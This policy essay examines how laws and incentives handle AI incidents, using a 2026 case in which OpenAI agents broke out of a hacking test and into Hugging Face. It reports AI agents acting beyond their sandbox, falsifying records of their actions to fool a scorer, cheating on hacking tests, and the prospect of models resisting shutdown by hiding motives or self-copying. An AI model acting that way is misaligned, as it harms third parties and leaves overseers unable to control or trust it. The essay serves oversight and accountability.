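Liability and the risk of losing customers' trust, however, give developers reasons to keep restrictions in place. A developer whose agent breaks into another company may have to pay for the damage, and its customers may leave. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* ends by arguing that "whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next". The principle is reasonable, but a victim can only sue a developer it can identify. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were responsible when it announced the attack, and found out from OpenAI.

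Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restriction would cost a developer $30 million in delayed research. Without it, there is a 5% chance of an incident that does $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million, so the restriction is worth having. But if the victims could trace the incident to the developer only half the time, the developer would expect to pay 0.5 × $50 million = $25 million, so it would save money by leaving the restriction out. It would expect to pay even less if the damage were more than it could afford.

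Customer trust has a similar weakness, because customers can react only to incidents they hear about. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that the July break-in looked from outside like a big warning, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Customers may also have no better model to switch to. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests, in 8% to 14% of cases.

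Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused profitable work after the summer's incidents, probably partly out of concern for their reputations. OpenAI's openness also earned it some credit with the victim, Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised its cooperation. These pressures worked best once the incident was public, so their effect depends heavily on whether companies have to report incidents.

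### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The plan must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights and handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

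The law does not require any particular sandbox or monitor. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law starts with transparency and builds the evidence for later regulation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

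A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the statute, lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone or something gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
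2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law sets the level for this at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

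The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit the first three, because nobody was hurt, no weights are known to have moved, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth comes closer, because some agents practised falsifying the records of their own actions in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the falsification seems to have been aimed at an automated scorer, and somebody would have had to show that it made a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic's incidents are further from the definition, since they involved no injury and no comparable attempt to deceive the developer.

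Booth reported that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act required OpenAI to disclose what happened. Booth says both laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That slightly overstates SB 53's threshold, because a single injury is enough under its first and third categories. Booth's practical point still holds, and Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI told Booth that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

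Legislators chose these thresholds late in the process. In California, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an Assembly committee's analysis. In New York, the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, said that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Bores was defending his own bill, but the California analysis shows that lawmakers there also considered a wider duty.

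California may still learn something about such events because large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These confidential summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. From January 2027 the office must also publish a yearly report on critical incidents, but only with anonymised and combined information.

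### What Europe's code adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it.

The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with others such as cyberattacks. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including self-exfiltration, within five days. It must report some other kinds of serious harm within 15 days.

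The break-in at Hugging Face fits this description much better than it fits California's, because a cybersecurity breach can be serious without injuring anyone. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and most of the July agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A minority ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an unreleased prototype, so OpenAI's duty to report may have depended on what those agents did. Anthropic's case is somewhat clearer for any model it was already selling in Europe, though a regulator would still have to decide whether the breaches were serious enough to require a report.

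In both California and Europe, the reporting deadline starts only when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report them. OpenAI staff saw in May that agents were online without permission but did not understand the scale of the problem until July, and Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

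Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. They cited the break-in as a reason for the bill, but the draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face announced anything. The earlier date helps explain why the bill doesn't fit the incident very well.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain developers to be able to do four things:

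- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to take such steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the department would check that it had obeyed. The developer could ask the department for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The developer could also go to court. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

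Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, but it counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where *red-teaming* means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults.

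Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July break-in began inside a structured test, but whether it stayed inside one is debatable. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the sandbox, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that it still applied. The incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute raise the same question. The spreadsheet agent that attacked OpenAI's package service in May was in training, which is arguably not testing.

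The bill is also limited to companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model that a developer uses only internally could therefore fall outside the bill, even though such models caused some of the worst trouble in 2026.

Even a law that clearly covered the break-in might not have stopped it. OpenAI could already shut down any agent it knew about, but it lost time because it did not know what its agents were doing. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the harder problem that a clever model may resist being switched off by hiding its motives, disabling the switch or copying itself elsewhere. A developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so it would need to detect the attempt to copy before the weights moved.

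Shutting down a widely used model would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that depend on such a model. If the government shut down the cottage firm's model in August, guests' letters would go unanswered until an employee took over. The bill would partly address this by requiring the Secretary to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

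By late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before a new Congress begins in January, when unfinished bills lapse. He also becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus that month, which would help him reintroduce the bill if it lapses. The progress of other AI bills gives little reason to expect a quick vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House.

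### A rival bill that counts near misses

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees. The bill would require developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with stricter duties for larger developers.

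The bill's definition of a critical safety incident fits what happened in July much better. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, three of the four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control of a model. On that reading, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in, as long as the authorities agreed that it had lost control of its agents.

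The power to intervene is narrower than the duty to report. According to a summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, one provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power could cover a model still under development, which Lieu's bill might not. But a break-in that downloaded four code repositories would probably not count as a catastrophe.

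The two bills also differ over state regulation. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace weaker state ones, but says he would reject a bill that prevents states from going further. On 19 November Trahan published an outline closer to his position, which would keep state laws that protect people better. Nobody had published a revised text by the end of the month, so developers still had to follow California's and New York's rules.

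### Who gets to investigate?

A government learns little from reports if only the developer can examine the evidence. After the July break-in, METR called on AI companies to log cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR's own study in May had already documented 44 cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

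Wijk and colleagues got much less than this at OpenAI. They and the company agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. They could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether the planned repairs would be effective. They had no direct access to the company's infrastructure and had to ask for data. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model involved, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

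OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected using keywords connected to the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied nearly 1,200 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. The extra material substantially changed their account. This is evidence that OpenAI cooperated, but also that the quality of the investigation depended on its willingness to keep doing so.

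The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to read the transcripts. They also admitted that some of their decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by the knowledge that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They stand by their conclusions. This dependence on companies' invitations is a good argument for giving investigators a legal right to the evidence.

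One online commenter on the report called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The board can investigate without an airline's permission. American law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide their mistakes from it. Lieu's bill would give the Department of Homeland Security some comparable powers, including demanding testimony and documents, but it would not create an independent investigator or guarantee that the public saw the results.

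### Are such rules premature?

Opponents of early regulation worry that it would slow useful research and help foreign competitors. Brookings cites disagreements over innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government as reasons federal rules stalled. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act share part of this concern. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and says the bill focuses on the largest developers. The competition argument is weaker if Cappos is right that companies skip controls when their rivals do, because a rule that binds them all removes much of the disadvantage. However, it would not bind a developer in a country with no such rule.

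Other critics think rules about runaway AI misdescribe the problem. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argues that people trained the models to find security flaws, gave them a hacking test and removed some of the safeguards. On this view, OpenAI needed to be more careful, and the law should hold it responsible as it would any company that ran a dangerous test badly. This argument is largely compatible with a duty to report, since nobody can hold a company responsible for an accident they never hear about. It is a better objection to the kill switch, which is meant for a model that people cannot otherwise control.

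Rules could also require the wrong precautions. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network, told Booth that stronger containment is needed but that even the best current practices may not be enough. A law that listed approved sandboxes might soon be out of date, and companies could treat compliance as proof of safety. California avoided this by letting developers write their own plans, but that also lets them set their own standards.

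The most practical objection to mandatory reporting is that officials might get far more reports than they could usefully read. They would if developers had to report every time a model got past its network restrictions in training, as Claude Mythos Preview occasionally did. A government could instead require reports only when an agent gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whether or not anyone is hurt and whether or not the agent was in a test. That rule would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies that Claude attacked, and judging by the public record, it would have produced only a handful of reports all summer.
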